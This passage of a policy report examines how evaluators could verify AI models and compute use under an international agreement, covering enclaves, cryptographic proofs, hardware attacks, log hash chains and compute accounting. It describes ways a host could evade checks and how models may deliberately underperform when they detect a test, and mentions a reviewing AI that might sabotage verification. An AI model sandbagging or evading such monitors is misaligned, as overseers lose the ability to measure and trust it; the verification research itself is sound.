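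AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, so full answers left the enclave. Trask and colleagues' stricter general design sends the evaluator only aggregate scores. In the biological project, full answers from a copy of the model that never refuses could be dangerous, so the host might insist on automatic grading inside the enclave, even though human specialists would probably grade difficult answers better.

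AVERI gave Google a confidential report on its findings, and nobody published a safety score for the model, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Trask and colleagues do not give the number of prompts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether keeping the prompts secret affected the findings, though the trials are good evidence that organisations with real secrets will agree to such a test.

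### What AVERI still had to take on trust

The detailed accounts of the trial come from its participants, and half of the technical report's thirty authors are affiliated with Google. The accounts nevertheless describe several ways the trial fell short of the design.

The first concerns the allowlist, which could work fully only if the team rebuilt Gemini's inference software entirely from operations in open-source libraries. They judged this too much engineering for the project and left some of Google's proprietary code in place, though AVERI could not inspect all of it and the tool could not check all of it against the list. They told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. The trial therefore did not fully test the method that is supposed to let each side run code the other cannot read.

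Outsiders also could not reproduce the operating system exactly. Google publishes the system's source code and the hashes that customers should expect, and outside reviewers have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so compiling the published code does not produce an identical file. A customer who sees the expected hash still has to trust Google or the reviewers that it belongs to the published code.

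Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Google therefore owned both the model and the computer, and was one of the parties vouching for the computer. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust the evaluator must place in Google. The arrangement seems to protect well against test questions accidentally ending up in training data, which was one of its main purposes. It protects much less against Google deliberately trying to read them.

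An agreement between rival states would need to separate these roles. The 2024 trial came closer to doing so because it used a cloud that neither Anthropic nor the British institute owned. A host and an evaluator could likewise choose a cloud company in a third country and require software that both governments could rebuild. The host would then have to let its encrypted weights leave its territory, and it might refuse, however good the encryption.

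As in 2024, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than computing. A treaty could settle much of the legal work in advance for all later tests. Code review would be harder to avoid, because the host's engineers would have to read every new piece of test code. Hurried reviewers might miss something, and a host that wanted to stall could review slowly.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also has a research agreement with OpenMined, which the US standards agency NIST announced in March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the partners will study ways to evaluate AI when models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential, including for reasons of national security. They plan to use PySyft, and the findings are meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement reports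 no results yet. Its example of something to measure is AI's effect on workers' productivity, which is very different from checking a rival's weapons research, but the work would give a government testing centre some practice with the same tools.

### Larger models and deeper access

One H100 was enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but it could not hold the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters (weights) needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each takes one byte, which is more than twelve H100s have combined. Trask and colleagues next aim to run tests on clusters of computers with encrypted connections. In their account of the earlier trial, they warned that such clusters might leak information through the timing of messages between chips, even if nobody could read the messages.

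Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has already used an enclave for a much larger model on a single machine. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

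Pour Demain's system also lets an evaluator do more than ask the model questions. The evaluator can record the model's activations, calculate gradients and alter the model's internal values to see how the answers change. An evaluator of the biological project would want this sort of access when looking for sandbagging. The system also restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. It is one attempt at the flexible but secure interface that Casper and colleagues called an open research problem.

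An enclave's computing overhead depends on what the evaluator does. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5 per cent, a figure they took from a 2023 Nvidia publication and did not measure in their trial. In Pour Demain's tests, the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7 per cent in ordinary use and by 33.4 per cent when the evaluators were also recording activations.

McCann-Sayles and Verma attribute most of the difference to communication between the computer's main processor and its AI chips. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes hundreds of operations. Normally, the AI chip stores the whole sequence of operations and repeats it after a single instruction. The tool that records activations turns this off, so the main processor has to send instructions for each operation separately, over an encrypted link.

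Recording activations is slow even without an enclave. In one set of Pour Demain's timings, a run took 0.445 seconds without the enclave or the recording tool and 2.168 seconds with both. An evaluator could tolerate that nearly fivefold increase for a few thousand questions, and McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could reduce the delay.

These costs are small mainly because AI chips can now be part of an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built their 2025 prototype on an Amazon enclave that used only ordinary processors. Testing a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. On an AI chip without an enclave, the same model cost $0.12 and ran about 110 times faster. The enclave accounted for only about half of the $5.80, and most of the gap came from not using an AI chip.

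They also had to compress the model to save memory. The compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one, although some of the difference may be due to the compressed version's shorter input limit. An evaluator who had to compress a model to fit it into an enclave might therefore underestimate what the original can do.

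All of these projects ran already-trained models. An evaluator who wanted to repeat the biological project's fine-tuning would need an enclave that could also train a model. Schnabl and colleagues say their design could accommodate fine-tuning as a preparatory step, but they have not built that part.

### Relying on mathematics instead of a chip

Parties that do not trust any available manufacturer could turn to cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The host would first publish a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash and prevents the host from changing them later without detection. It would then run the model and produce a mathematical proof that the committed weights gave the model's answer. The evaluator could check the proof on its own computer without seeing the weights.

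To produce a zero-knowledge proof, the host has to run the model on the evaluator's question, so in this arrangement it sees the question. The proof can protect the host's weights and protect the evaluator from a false answer, but it does not keep the test secret from the host.

Until recently it was also extremely slow. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, needed 986 seconds to create the commitment for a model with 13 billion parameters and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 18 days, and concludes that such methods were impractical for commercial services.

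That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. *Sable* (2026) instead divides the time for a proof by the number of tokens it covers as well as the size of the model, and gives the result in picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. By this measure, a zkLLM proof that covered the whole 2,000-token answer at once would take about 13 minutes. Newer systems are considerably faster:

| Proof system | Model | Proving time per parameter and token | Keeps weights secret? |
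|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 picoseconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds | No |
| FlashProve | A larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token | 0.56 picoseconds, counting only the parameters in use | Yes |

Better chips account for part of the improvement, and the systems do not prove exactly the same thing, but the old conclusion no longer holds for a small, planned test. At FlashProve's rate, one H100 could prove 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, from a model using 30 billion parameters at a time, in less than five hours. The laboratory in the biological project has a thousand H100s.

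Proving still takes far more computing time than running a model in an enclave. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. An H100 working at half its maximum speed would do both in about 0.004 picoseconds, so FlashProve takes more than a hundred times as long. Models rarely generate text that efficiently, so the gap in practice would be smaller, but still much larger than the few per cent of overhead that an enclave adds.

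Faster methods exist if the host is willing to reveal a little of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one use of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own scheme took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the whole calculation and a small fraction of a millisecond to produce a proof from that commitment. The evaluator could check the result in about 12 milliseconds. Each proof contains some of the model's weights, so the host would have to limit how many proofs it gave out.

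Other recent work comes closer to what an evaluator of the biological project would need. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs for commercial AI services in which the developer fixes the weights when it publishes the commitment, before anyone asks for a proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies such proofs to training, which might eventually help show that the laboratory had fine-tuned its model as declared. The proof for a 512-token test sequence took 130.6 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The commitment took longer, at a little over two minutes per billion parameters.

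Secure multi-party computation could hide both the weights and the questions without an enclave. Each side splits its secret into pieces that look random on their own and distributes them among several computers. The computers calculate the result together, and none of them has enough pieces to reconstruct either secret. They must exchange messages throughout the calculation, so its speed depends on the connection between them as well as on their chips. This could be a serious problem for a large model if the computers were in different countries. OpenMined lists this among several techniques that have mature components but that organisations have struggled to turn into practical infrastructure.

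An evaluator could combine two methods in one test, asking for zero-knowledge proofs on questions it is willing to reveal and using an enclave for the ones it wants to keep secret.

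## Can the evaluator know that the model is the real one and performing at full strength?

A test in an enclave produces a score for one file of weights. The evaluator still has to confirm that the laboratory uses the same file in its research, that nobody has tampered with the machine that signed the result, and that the model answered as well as it could. A host could load the right weights on a machine it has secretly tampered with, or use an intact machine to run a model it has trained to fail.

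### Tying the tested weights to the weights in use

A host that submits a weak version of the model for testing and uses a stronger one elsewhere doesn't need to break an enclave, because the hardware's report on the weak version would be accurate. To prevent this, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that the hardware hash the weights and inference code during the test and again during the laboratory's ordinary work, so that an inspector can compare the two hashes.

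In the biological project, the host would hand over a hash of the original model's weights before work starts. This commits the host only to the file it chose to declare, which may not be its best model.

The staff then make two modified copies, which the evaluator cannot verify with the original hash. Changing a single weight or storing the same weights at lower precision produces a completely different hash. An evaluator who sees mismatched hashes cannot tell a trivial edit from a different model. Honest laboratories would regularly cause such mismatches, because developers often modify a model between outside testing and release.

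Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure version history. For each new version, the laboratory could record the hash of the new weights, the hash of the version it came from, and hashes of the data and code that produced the change. An evaluator could then check whether one model descends from another with only small modifications. It could also verify an entry by repeating part of the declared training from the earlier weights and comparing the results. An exact match would require the host to train with settings that make the arithmetic repeatable, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences.

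Finally, the evaluator needs evidence of which model the researchers actually run. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes one possibility, a ledger in which the hardware records the hash of every model loaded into its memory, with the time. The ledger would probably depend on the chip's secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could forge entries.

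The other is a timed challenge that relies less on the key. The evaluator sends each declared chip a random problem that the chip can solve quickly only if the declared weights are already in its memory. Harack and colleagues suggest a limit of about 50 milliseconds. Loading a large model takes at least several seconds, so a chip running something else could not switch models in time. If the evaluator challenges all the declared chips at once, the host also cannot use a chip that holds the declared model to answer for one that doesn't. A neutral computer with a copy of the model could check the answers later. Nobody has yet designed a suitable problem, which would have to be hard to shortcut and small enough not to interrupt the laboratory's work.

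With all of this in place, the evaluator of the biological project would have good evidence that the declared chips ran the declared versions, but none about chips outside the system. Harack and colleagues similarly note that when a state opens any record system to inspection, it is hard to show that no secret parallel system exists. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that even proving that the same model was trained, evaluated and deployed was one to four years away.

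### Detecting a swap from the answers

An evaluator may have only an ordinary interface, without attestation. Researchers have studied how to check which model is answering in this situation for commercial reasons, since a company can charge for one model and quietly answer some requests with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined ways such a company could avoid detection, including mixing answers from both models at random and recognising test questions. Statistical comparisons of the answers withstood some of these tactics and failed against others. The model's output probabilities gave stronger guarantees, but a dishonest provider can stop returning them.

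*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test whose prompts look like ordinary traffic, so the provider has no obvious sign that it should send them to the genuine model. An evaluator assessing biological weapons risks would find this hard to imitate, because its most important questions look nothing like ordinary traffic.

The most recent method works from text alone. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, requires the auditor to have its own copy of the model that the provider claims to use. The auditor collects about 200 answers and calculates how surprising each would be if the claimed model had written it. A word has high surprisal if the model considered it unlikely. Each answer gets a score:

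z = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ standard deviation

Honest providers choose different settings, which complicates this. A higher temperature, for instance, makes a model's choice of words more random and raises the scores of all its answers together. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the provider if there are more of these than honest settings would normally produce.

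Across 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. The results below are the share of simulated audits that caught the swap when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests and the provider's default settings.

| Model swapped in | 5% of answers swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
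| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model of a different design | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller related model | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same older model from two different services. The auditor usually caught one at a 10 per cent swap and never caught the other, even with 400 requests. Detection evidently depends heavily on how a provider runs the substitute. This is a problem for an evaluator of the biological project, because the versions a host would want to swap are closely related.

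Two earlier methods, including the rank-based one, caught none of the 10 per cent swaps in *API-TAIL*'s comparisons. *API-TAIL* tested adapted versions of both and promotes a competing method, so other researchers should repeat the comparisons before anyone dismisses the older tests.

A foreign evaluator may be able to work around the need for a copy of the claimed model, whose weights the host won't hand over. The evaluator could collect answers through the interface, then have an enclave score them against the weights the host had committed to. Only the number of anomalous answers would need to leave the enclave. For a model of this size, the scoring takes two to eight minutes on one AI chip.

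This would show whether the interface serves the committed weights, so it could catch a commercial provider that promises a strong model and delivers a weak one. But a host hiding its progress could declare a weak model and serve that same model, and every answer would match. Only evidence about what the laboratory runs internally could reveal the stronger model.

### When the host owns the machine

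Evaluators can place little trust in an attestation if the host can steal the key that signs it. In 2025, researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on enclaves, which are technically called trusted execution environments (TEEs). According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest enclave designs. They also showed that the attack breaks the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which would let an attacker run AI work without the enclave's protections. The attack required physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 worth of parts.

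Intel and AMD responded that they do not design these products to resist physical attacks. AMD said it planned no mitigations, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company renting computers from a large cloud provider, because the provider guards its buildings and a stranger would struggle to get near the machine. Those guards don't protect a foreign evaluator if the machine is in the host's building, because they work for the party that has a reason to attack it. A successful attack could expose the evaluator's questions, and a stolen signing key could let the host produce a convincing attestation for a test that was not run as described.

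Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers a robust repair unrealistic for now because it would require changes inside the processor, and proposes checking who runs the machine instead. The organisation that runs it signs a certificate for the processor's unique identity number, and the customer compares that number with the one in the attestation. The check adds about five milliseconds. But the scheme assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, so it would not protect an evaluator from a host that runs the machine. It might help if a trustworthy third party ran the machine.

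Pressure on the chip's manufacturer is a separate danger. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer knows either the signing key or the secret from which the chip derives it. A government that could force the manufacturer to hand over either one might be able to forge attestations without touching the machine, and guards, cameras and certificates of ownership would not prevent this.

Scher and Thiergart doubted the hardware before these attacks became public. Assuming that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat, they concluded that existing chips may not be secure enough for international verification. Nvidia did not design its enclave technology to withstand advanced physical threats, but Scher and Thiergart were more worried that AI chips had not had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident in their security. If the flaws turned out to be irreparable, they thought it could take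 several years to provide even the basic guarantees that the evaluator has tested the right model and that neither side's secrets have leaked. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 restatement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both work, repeats the warning about existing chips.

The attacks of 2025 make that judgement look right. Enclaves are still useful, because a host would have to decide to cheat, gain access to the machine and keep the operation secret. For low-stakes tests between friendly countries, that may be enough of a deterrent. But an expense of $1,000 would not deter a rival, so an evaluator from a rival country that relied only on an enclave in the host's building would be trusting the host.

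### A data centre that both sides have inspected

As a remedy, Harack and colleagues propose moving the sensitive tests to a data centre that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor. A neutral state or an international institution would run it. In normal operation, nothing could enter or leave unless both the host and the evaluator agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory without the other's consent, in case someone tried to seize the building.

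For the biological project, the laboratory's machines would produce commitments to the weights, data and code in use. The host would later send encrypted copies of the files to the neutral centre, where a computer would check them against the commitments. The test would then proceed much as it does in an enclave.

People must visit the site to set this up. Inspectors would need to confirm that the building matches its plans, that the machines are the expected ones, and that no unexplained cables or devices connect to them. Harack and colleagues expect intensive inspection at first, then occasional visits at random, when the operators replace equipment, or when one side demands a check. Between visits, cameras, microphones and motion sensors could detect tampering without recording the calculations on the chips.

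The inspectors would struggle to check the chips, because manufacturers keep their designs secret and nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Inspecting the building therefore protects against its operator much better than against the chips' manufacturer. Cutting the centre off from outside networks would make it harder for a chip with a hidden flaw to send secrets out, but the chip could still falsify a result. Running some of the checks on simpler devices, such as networking equipment, could partly address this, because both sides could examine those devices or manufacture them together on older production lines.

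If automatic tests give an ambiguous answer, Harack and colleagues would let human assessors examine agreed parts of the material inside the centre. For each judgement, an assessor would send out only one bit of information, indicating whether the material complies. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to accept restrictions afterwards, such as a ban on working for any state or important AI company for several years.

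Harack and colleagues believe construction of such a centre could begin immediately, but they list security problems that have no publicly known robust solution. They consider its feasibility one of the main questions on which the future of AI verification depends.

The centre would also not remove the need to visit the host's own site. It can check that a file matches a commitment, but the commitment is credible only if the laboratory produced it honestly on its own machines. Harack and colleagues assume that both sides inspect and continuously monitor all the hardware involved, including that in the host's data centres. An evaluator who tested the declared files in a neutral country without inspecting the laboratory's machines could trust the results, but could not be sure where the files came from.

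### Models that perform below their ability

Even if the weights are genuine and the hardware is sound, the score may understate the model's ability. Users often keep discovering new capabilities for months after a model's release, so Harack and colleagues regard any test result as a lower bound. To confirm that a model is no stronger than the host declared, an evaluator needs an upper bound, and Scher writes that nobody can currently provide one.

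A dishonest host could train the model to give mediocre answers to dangerous questions unless the prompt contained a password. A random password of twelve letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possible values, so an evaluator could not realistically guess it. The commitment and the attestation would both be accurate, since the evaluator would be testing the same file that the laboratory uses, but only the laboratory's researchers would know the password.

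Harack and colleagues warn that fine-tuning, the obvious countermeasure, might not undo a thorough lock as easily as it undoes refusal training. The usual fine-tuning methods strengthen whatever traces of an ability appear in the model's answers, and a well-locked model might show none. They call this an open area of investigation. They are also unsure whether skilled people with full access would detect the lock without a lot of time and computing power.

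Evaluators may find a password lock more easily in the training material than in the finished model. To create the lock, the host needs examples that teach the model when to perform well and when not to. A program could search the biological project's fine-tuning data for strings that repeatedly appear before good answers and nowhere else. Harack and colleagues think inspecting the data and training code might uncover a password, but they also think a host might be able to manipulate the data in ways that are hard to detect.

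They suggest another check for new training methods. The evaluator, or a neutral centre, would use the host's method to train several small models on known data and measure how ability grows with computation. If the host's large model fell far below the resulting curve, it might not be performing at full strength. This check would be rough at best. Scher notes that researchers still have no strong basis for predicting how the inputs to AI development will affect a model's abilities, so a model performing at full strength could also fall below the curve.

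A model may also underperform without any instruction from its developer. To do so on purpose, it must be able to tell that it is being tested, and newer models are getting better at this. Scher writes that the field lacks evaluation techniques that are robust to such models, citing among other evidence Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An evaluator could try to disguise its test by mixing the questions with real requests from the laboratory's work. It could also check the model's activations for signs that the model has recognized the test, if the host allowed access to them.

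If the host arranged for the model to underperform, the host has made a false declaration. If the model underperformed deliberately without being prompted, the host may be as badly misled as the evaluator, and both would want to know. The evaluator cannot tell which happened from a low score alone.

Testing a model by itself can also understate a laboratory's capabilities. Harack and colleagues describe the problem of several smaller models that work together as one powerful system. Each model might pass a test on its own. In the biological project, the evaluator would need to test the model with the same tools and companion models the researchers use, so the host would have to declare those too.

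Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out the full capability of a sufficiently advanced AI system. Harack and colleagues suggest a cruder safeguard that would make hidden abilities matter less, limiting models to somewhat below the smallest size that could pose a serious threat. The biological project could not rely on this because its purpose is to study a model that may already be dangerous.

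According to MIRI, AI capabilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them in 2026, but evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed progress. They could then spend years studying the same few models. Catching up seems plausible for hidden abilities that patient work can uncover, but less so for abilities locked behind a good password.

### Testing again for unexplained gains

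Since one test cannot establish a model's maximum ability, an evaluator can look for changes over time. In one of Scher's verification mechanisms, third-party testers would examine models repeatedly and ask about any gains, since an agreement that restricts computation and research should allow little improvement. Scher thinks this would be useful where evaluators can see little of the development process, for instance because governments won't accept closer monitoring.

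The evaluator needs a stable baseline. It could test the original model at the start of the agreement and keep a commitment to its weights. At each later date, it would test both the original and the current version on the same questions, which should be new to the host, with the same tools and amount of computation.

Retesting the original matters because the evaluator's methods will improve. Suppose the current version scores 50 per cent on a test where the original scored 40 per cent a year earlier. If the original now also scores 50 per cent, the evaluator has found a better way to prompt the model or has written easier questions, and the model has not improved. If the original still scores 40 per cent, the host needs to explain why the current version scores higher.

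Some gains will be due to chance. With 400 questions and scores near 50 per cent, the difference between two equally able versions has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. A rise of about six points or more would then occur by chance in roughly one comparison in twenty. If three models are tested every quarter for two years, the chance of at least one false alarm in the 24 comparisons is about 70 per cent. The evaluator could repeat a suspicious test with more questions before raising it with the host.

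A real gain can also have a lawful cause. The biological project has permission to fine-tune a copy on technical biology, so that copy should improve at biology. Even a gain in programming would not be conclusive, because training in one subject can improve performance in another, and no one can say precisely by how much. New software around the model might also raise its score without any change to the weights. Scher therefore concludes that measured performance can only show that further investigation is needed and cannot be definitive evidence.

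Treating every gain as a breach would also give an honest host a reason to make its models look weak, or to refuse tests that might produce an awkward result. A gain should instead give the evaluator the right to ask for information it could not see before. The evaluator might start with the version history and repeat the declared training to see whether it produces the same improvement. If it does, the declared work explains the gain, and the remaining question is whether the exemption allowed that work. If it does not, the evaluator would have grounds to demand the training code, the data and an account of how the chips were used.

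A series of flat scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because a host could lock each new ability behind a password as it appeared. The method also fails on a model that the host never submits. Scher and Thiergart would have intelligence agencies look for signs that a country has far more capable systems than the ones it offers for testing. Widespread use in the economy or the armed forces might reveal such systems. They expect it to be much harder to spot a model that a state uses only for cyber operations or for developing more AI. A laboratory that used a false safety project as cover would be hiding AI development of this kind.

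## Can logs and compute records show that research is what it claims to be?

A laboratory that uses a safety project as cover could pass every test of its models and still devote some computing time to forbidden work. To detect this, the evaluator has to compare the laboratory's records of the project with what the chips did. Three of the host's claims depend on these records: that the records are complete and unaltered, that the code, data and computing served the stated safety question, and that the results were not used in prohibited training.

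### What an evaluation log holds

An evaluation log records a test. Each time a model answers a question, the testing software can add an entry with the time, model version, prompt, answer, any tools the model used and their output, settings, and score. In the biological project, one entry might show that on the ninth day the copy fine-tuned on technical biology attempted task 212 with a search tool, and that a specialist gave its answer three points out of five. Fine-tuning needs a different entry, listing the code, data files, chips, and start and finish times.

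From these entries an evaluator can recalculate the laboratory's scores, and check whether the final report left out runs with awkward results. But the log sits on the host's servers, where the host can edit it. A hash chain makes later edits visible. The software calculates a new hash for every entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n)

Here H is the hash function and h(n) is the hash after entry number n. Suppose the log has 10,000 entries and someone later changes the score in entry 4,000. That changes h(4,000), which is used to calculate h(4,001), so every later hash changes too, up to h(10,000).

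The host could recalculate all of these hashes in moments, so the chain doesn't protect against tampering while only the host has it. The evaluator needs to receive the newest hash at regular intervals. If the host sends it every midnight, the host can rewrite undetected only the entries made since the last midnight. When the evaluator reads the log after thirty days, it recalculates the chain and compares the results with the thirty hashes it has stored. Editing, deleting, adding or swapping entries covered by those hashes would produce a mismatch. A hash is usually 32 bytes long and reveals practically nothing about the entries, so a host has little reason to refuse to send it.

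The hash chain proves only that nobody changed the log after the hash left the building. If the laboratory switches off logging for two nights, the next entry follows the last one and the chain shows no gap. The laboratory can also keep a second, undisclosed log, or write "biology evaluation" beside a run that trained something else, and the chain would not reveal either. Scher suggests a similar record for software, a cryptographically signed ledger of a laboratory's code that inspectors can audit later. The ledger would establish which code the laboratory registered, but it would not show whether the laboratory's chips ran that code.

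### Comparing the log with the chips' working hours

To find missing entries, the evaluator needs a second record that the host can't easily adjust to match the first. Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, and the evaluator verifies it. The host then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to have allowed a violation.

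The biological project has 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. If logged work accounts for 690,000 of them, and repairs and idle time account for another 22,800, then 7,200 chip-hours, or 1 per cent, are unexplained.

The evaluator has to measure the chips' activity separately from the log, and one option is to measure how much electricity they use. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that the energy reaching a data centre gives a reasonable approximation of how much computing it does, but they warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Meters on each rack of chips would presumably do better than one meter for the building, but they still wouldn't show what the chips were computing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify a chip's activity from its power consumption if a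 state was trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful if the evaluator also gets temporary access to the code, because the evaluator could then record the pattern of power use for each declared kind of work.

A secure processor attached to each AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. Researchers who described this idea thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

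How accurate the accounts have to be depends on how much computing forbidden research needs. If the project's H100s run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the month's total is:

1,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁴ operations

An error of 1 per cent is therefore about 10²² operations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, gives an idea of what a laboratory could do with that much computing. It lists 36 innovations in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and adds up the computing in the papers that introduced them. Scher's figures for about half of these innovations, eight H100s or 10²¹ operations, come from this study.

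A metering error of 1 per cent could thus hide about ten experiments of 10²¹ operations each. It could also hide eight H100s that ran all month. Some very influential innovations needed far less, at least in their published experiments:

| Published experiments | Operations | Share of the project's computing | Time on all 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, a method of adjusting a model's weights during training | 1.76 × 10¹⁹ | 0.002% | 44 seconds |
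| The transformer, the design behind most language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.004% | Under 2 minutes |
| FlashAttention, a faster way of doing a central step in the transformer | 6.22 × 10²⁰ | 0.06% | 26 minutes |
| An experiment at the 10²¹ level | 10²¹ | 0.1% | 42 minutes |

Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers. The researchers presumably had failures as well, so the real work used more computing than Barnett counted. But nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computing in total. Several of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Their inventors only had to run them briefly on enough chips to see that they worked, so a meter that measures total computing will not detect experiments like these.

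Among the other 27, the computing used grew about two and a half times a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028, equal to all the computing in the biological project, and diverting 1 per cent of that project's computing would achieve very little. This projection is unreliable because the trend comes from laboratories that had plenty of chips. Barnett expects researchers with fewer chips to run smaller experiments and look for ideas that take less computing to test.

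As Scher points out, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a laboratory that wanted to use its discovery would eventually have to test it at a larger scale. Compute accounts make these larger runs much easier to detect. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about three times the project's entire compute allowance, which no plausible metering error could hide.

The evaluator can learn more by comparing the log with the meter hour by hour than by comparing monthly totals. If all 1,000 chips ran at high load for 42 minutes on a night when the log says they were idle, the mismatch would be obvious. Ten chips used secretly all month would be harder to notice. The host could also hide work inside a declared job, for instance by recording three hours for a fine-tuning run that took two. To notice that, the evaluator has to know how long the job should take.

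### Re-running a random sample

An evaluator can test log entries by rerunning a random sample of the logged runs with the recorded model, code, data and settings, then comparing the output and running time with the log. It should choose the sample only after receiving the hash that covers those entries, because otherwise the host could alter the chosen entries first. The reruns also need a computer that both sides trust not to leak the host's files, a requirement Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

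Suppose a fraction f of the logged runs is mislabelled. One randomly chosen run is then honest with probability 1 − f, and k of them are all honest with probability (1 − f)ᵏ if the log is much longer than the sample. The probability of catching at least one mislabelled run is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 per cent of the runs are mislabelled, 300 re-runs have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only one run in 10,000 is mislabelled, that chance falls to about 3 per cent, and the evaluator would need about 30,000 re-runs to raise it to 95 per cent.

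If an evaluator checks log entries at random, a host can hide forbidden work in a few long runs among thousands of short, legitimate ones. The evaluator can instead choose chip-hours at random and re-run whatever the chips were doing at those times. A run that used 1 per cent of the computing would then turn up in about 1 per cent of the draws, however many short runs surrounded it. Splitting the run into pieces wouldn't help the host, because the pieces would still use the same share of the computing. In a project of 10²⁴ operations, 300 draws would have a 26 per cent chance of finding a single experiment of 10²¹ operations, and 3,000 draws would have a 95 per cent chance. If there were ten such experiments, 300 draws would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

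Even 26 per cent might deter a government that expected serious consequences, but it would be less likely to deter one that thought a single breakthrough was worth the risk.

Long runs take a lot of compute to repeat in full. If the laboratory saves checkpoints, the evaluator can start from one and repeat only the stretch up to the next, which makes checking thousands of draws more realistic.

A re-run can expose a log entry that does not match what the chips did, but it cannot find work that the laboratory never logged, so the evaluator also needs accurate meters. A re-run also cannot reveal that the laboratory lied about why it ran the work, because if the logged code and data are real, the result will match the original exactly.

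### Having an AI read the code

Somebody therefore has to read the code and judge whether it fits the project. A foreign engineer who did so might learn a lot about how the laboratory trains its models. Scher suggests having an AI system read the code and report only what is relevant to compliance, for example that a file contains a new training algorithm. The same system could read experiment logs and research documents. Scher puts this first among the mechanisms for monitoring declared laboratories. Companies already use AI tools to check code for bugs and security flaws, and some of these tools could be adapted.

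Scher sees difficulty both in letting an outside party verify that the right review takes place every time it should, and in ensuring that the reviewing AI is good at the work, hard to manipulate and not inclined to sabotage the verification. Hashes could help with the first problem. If each log entry includes the hash of the code that was run, and the reviewer signs the hash of everything it has read, the evaluator can look for runs whose code was never reviewed.

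Manipulation seems harder to deal with. A host with its own copy of the reviewing model could rewrite suspicious code until the model stopped flagging it. If the evaluator kept the model secret, the host would have to let an unknown program read its most valuable files, the same problem enclaves are meant to solve.

False alarms would also reduce the host's privacy. If the laboratory changed 2,000 files in the month and the reviewer wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, 20 files would need an explanation, and a person would probably have to look at the code in some of them.

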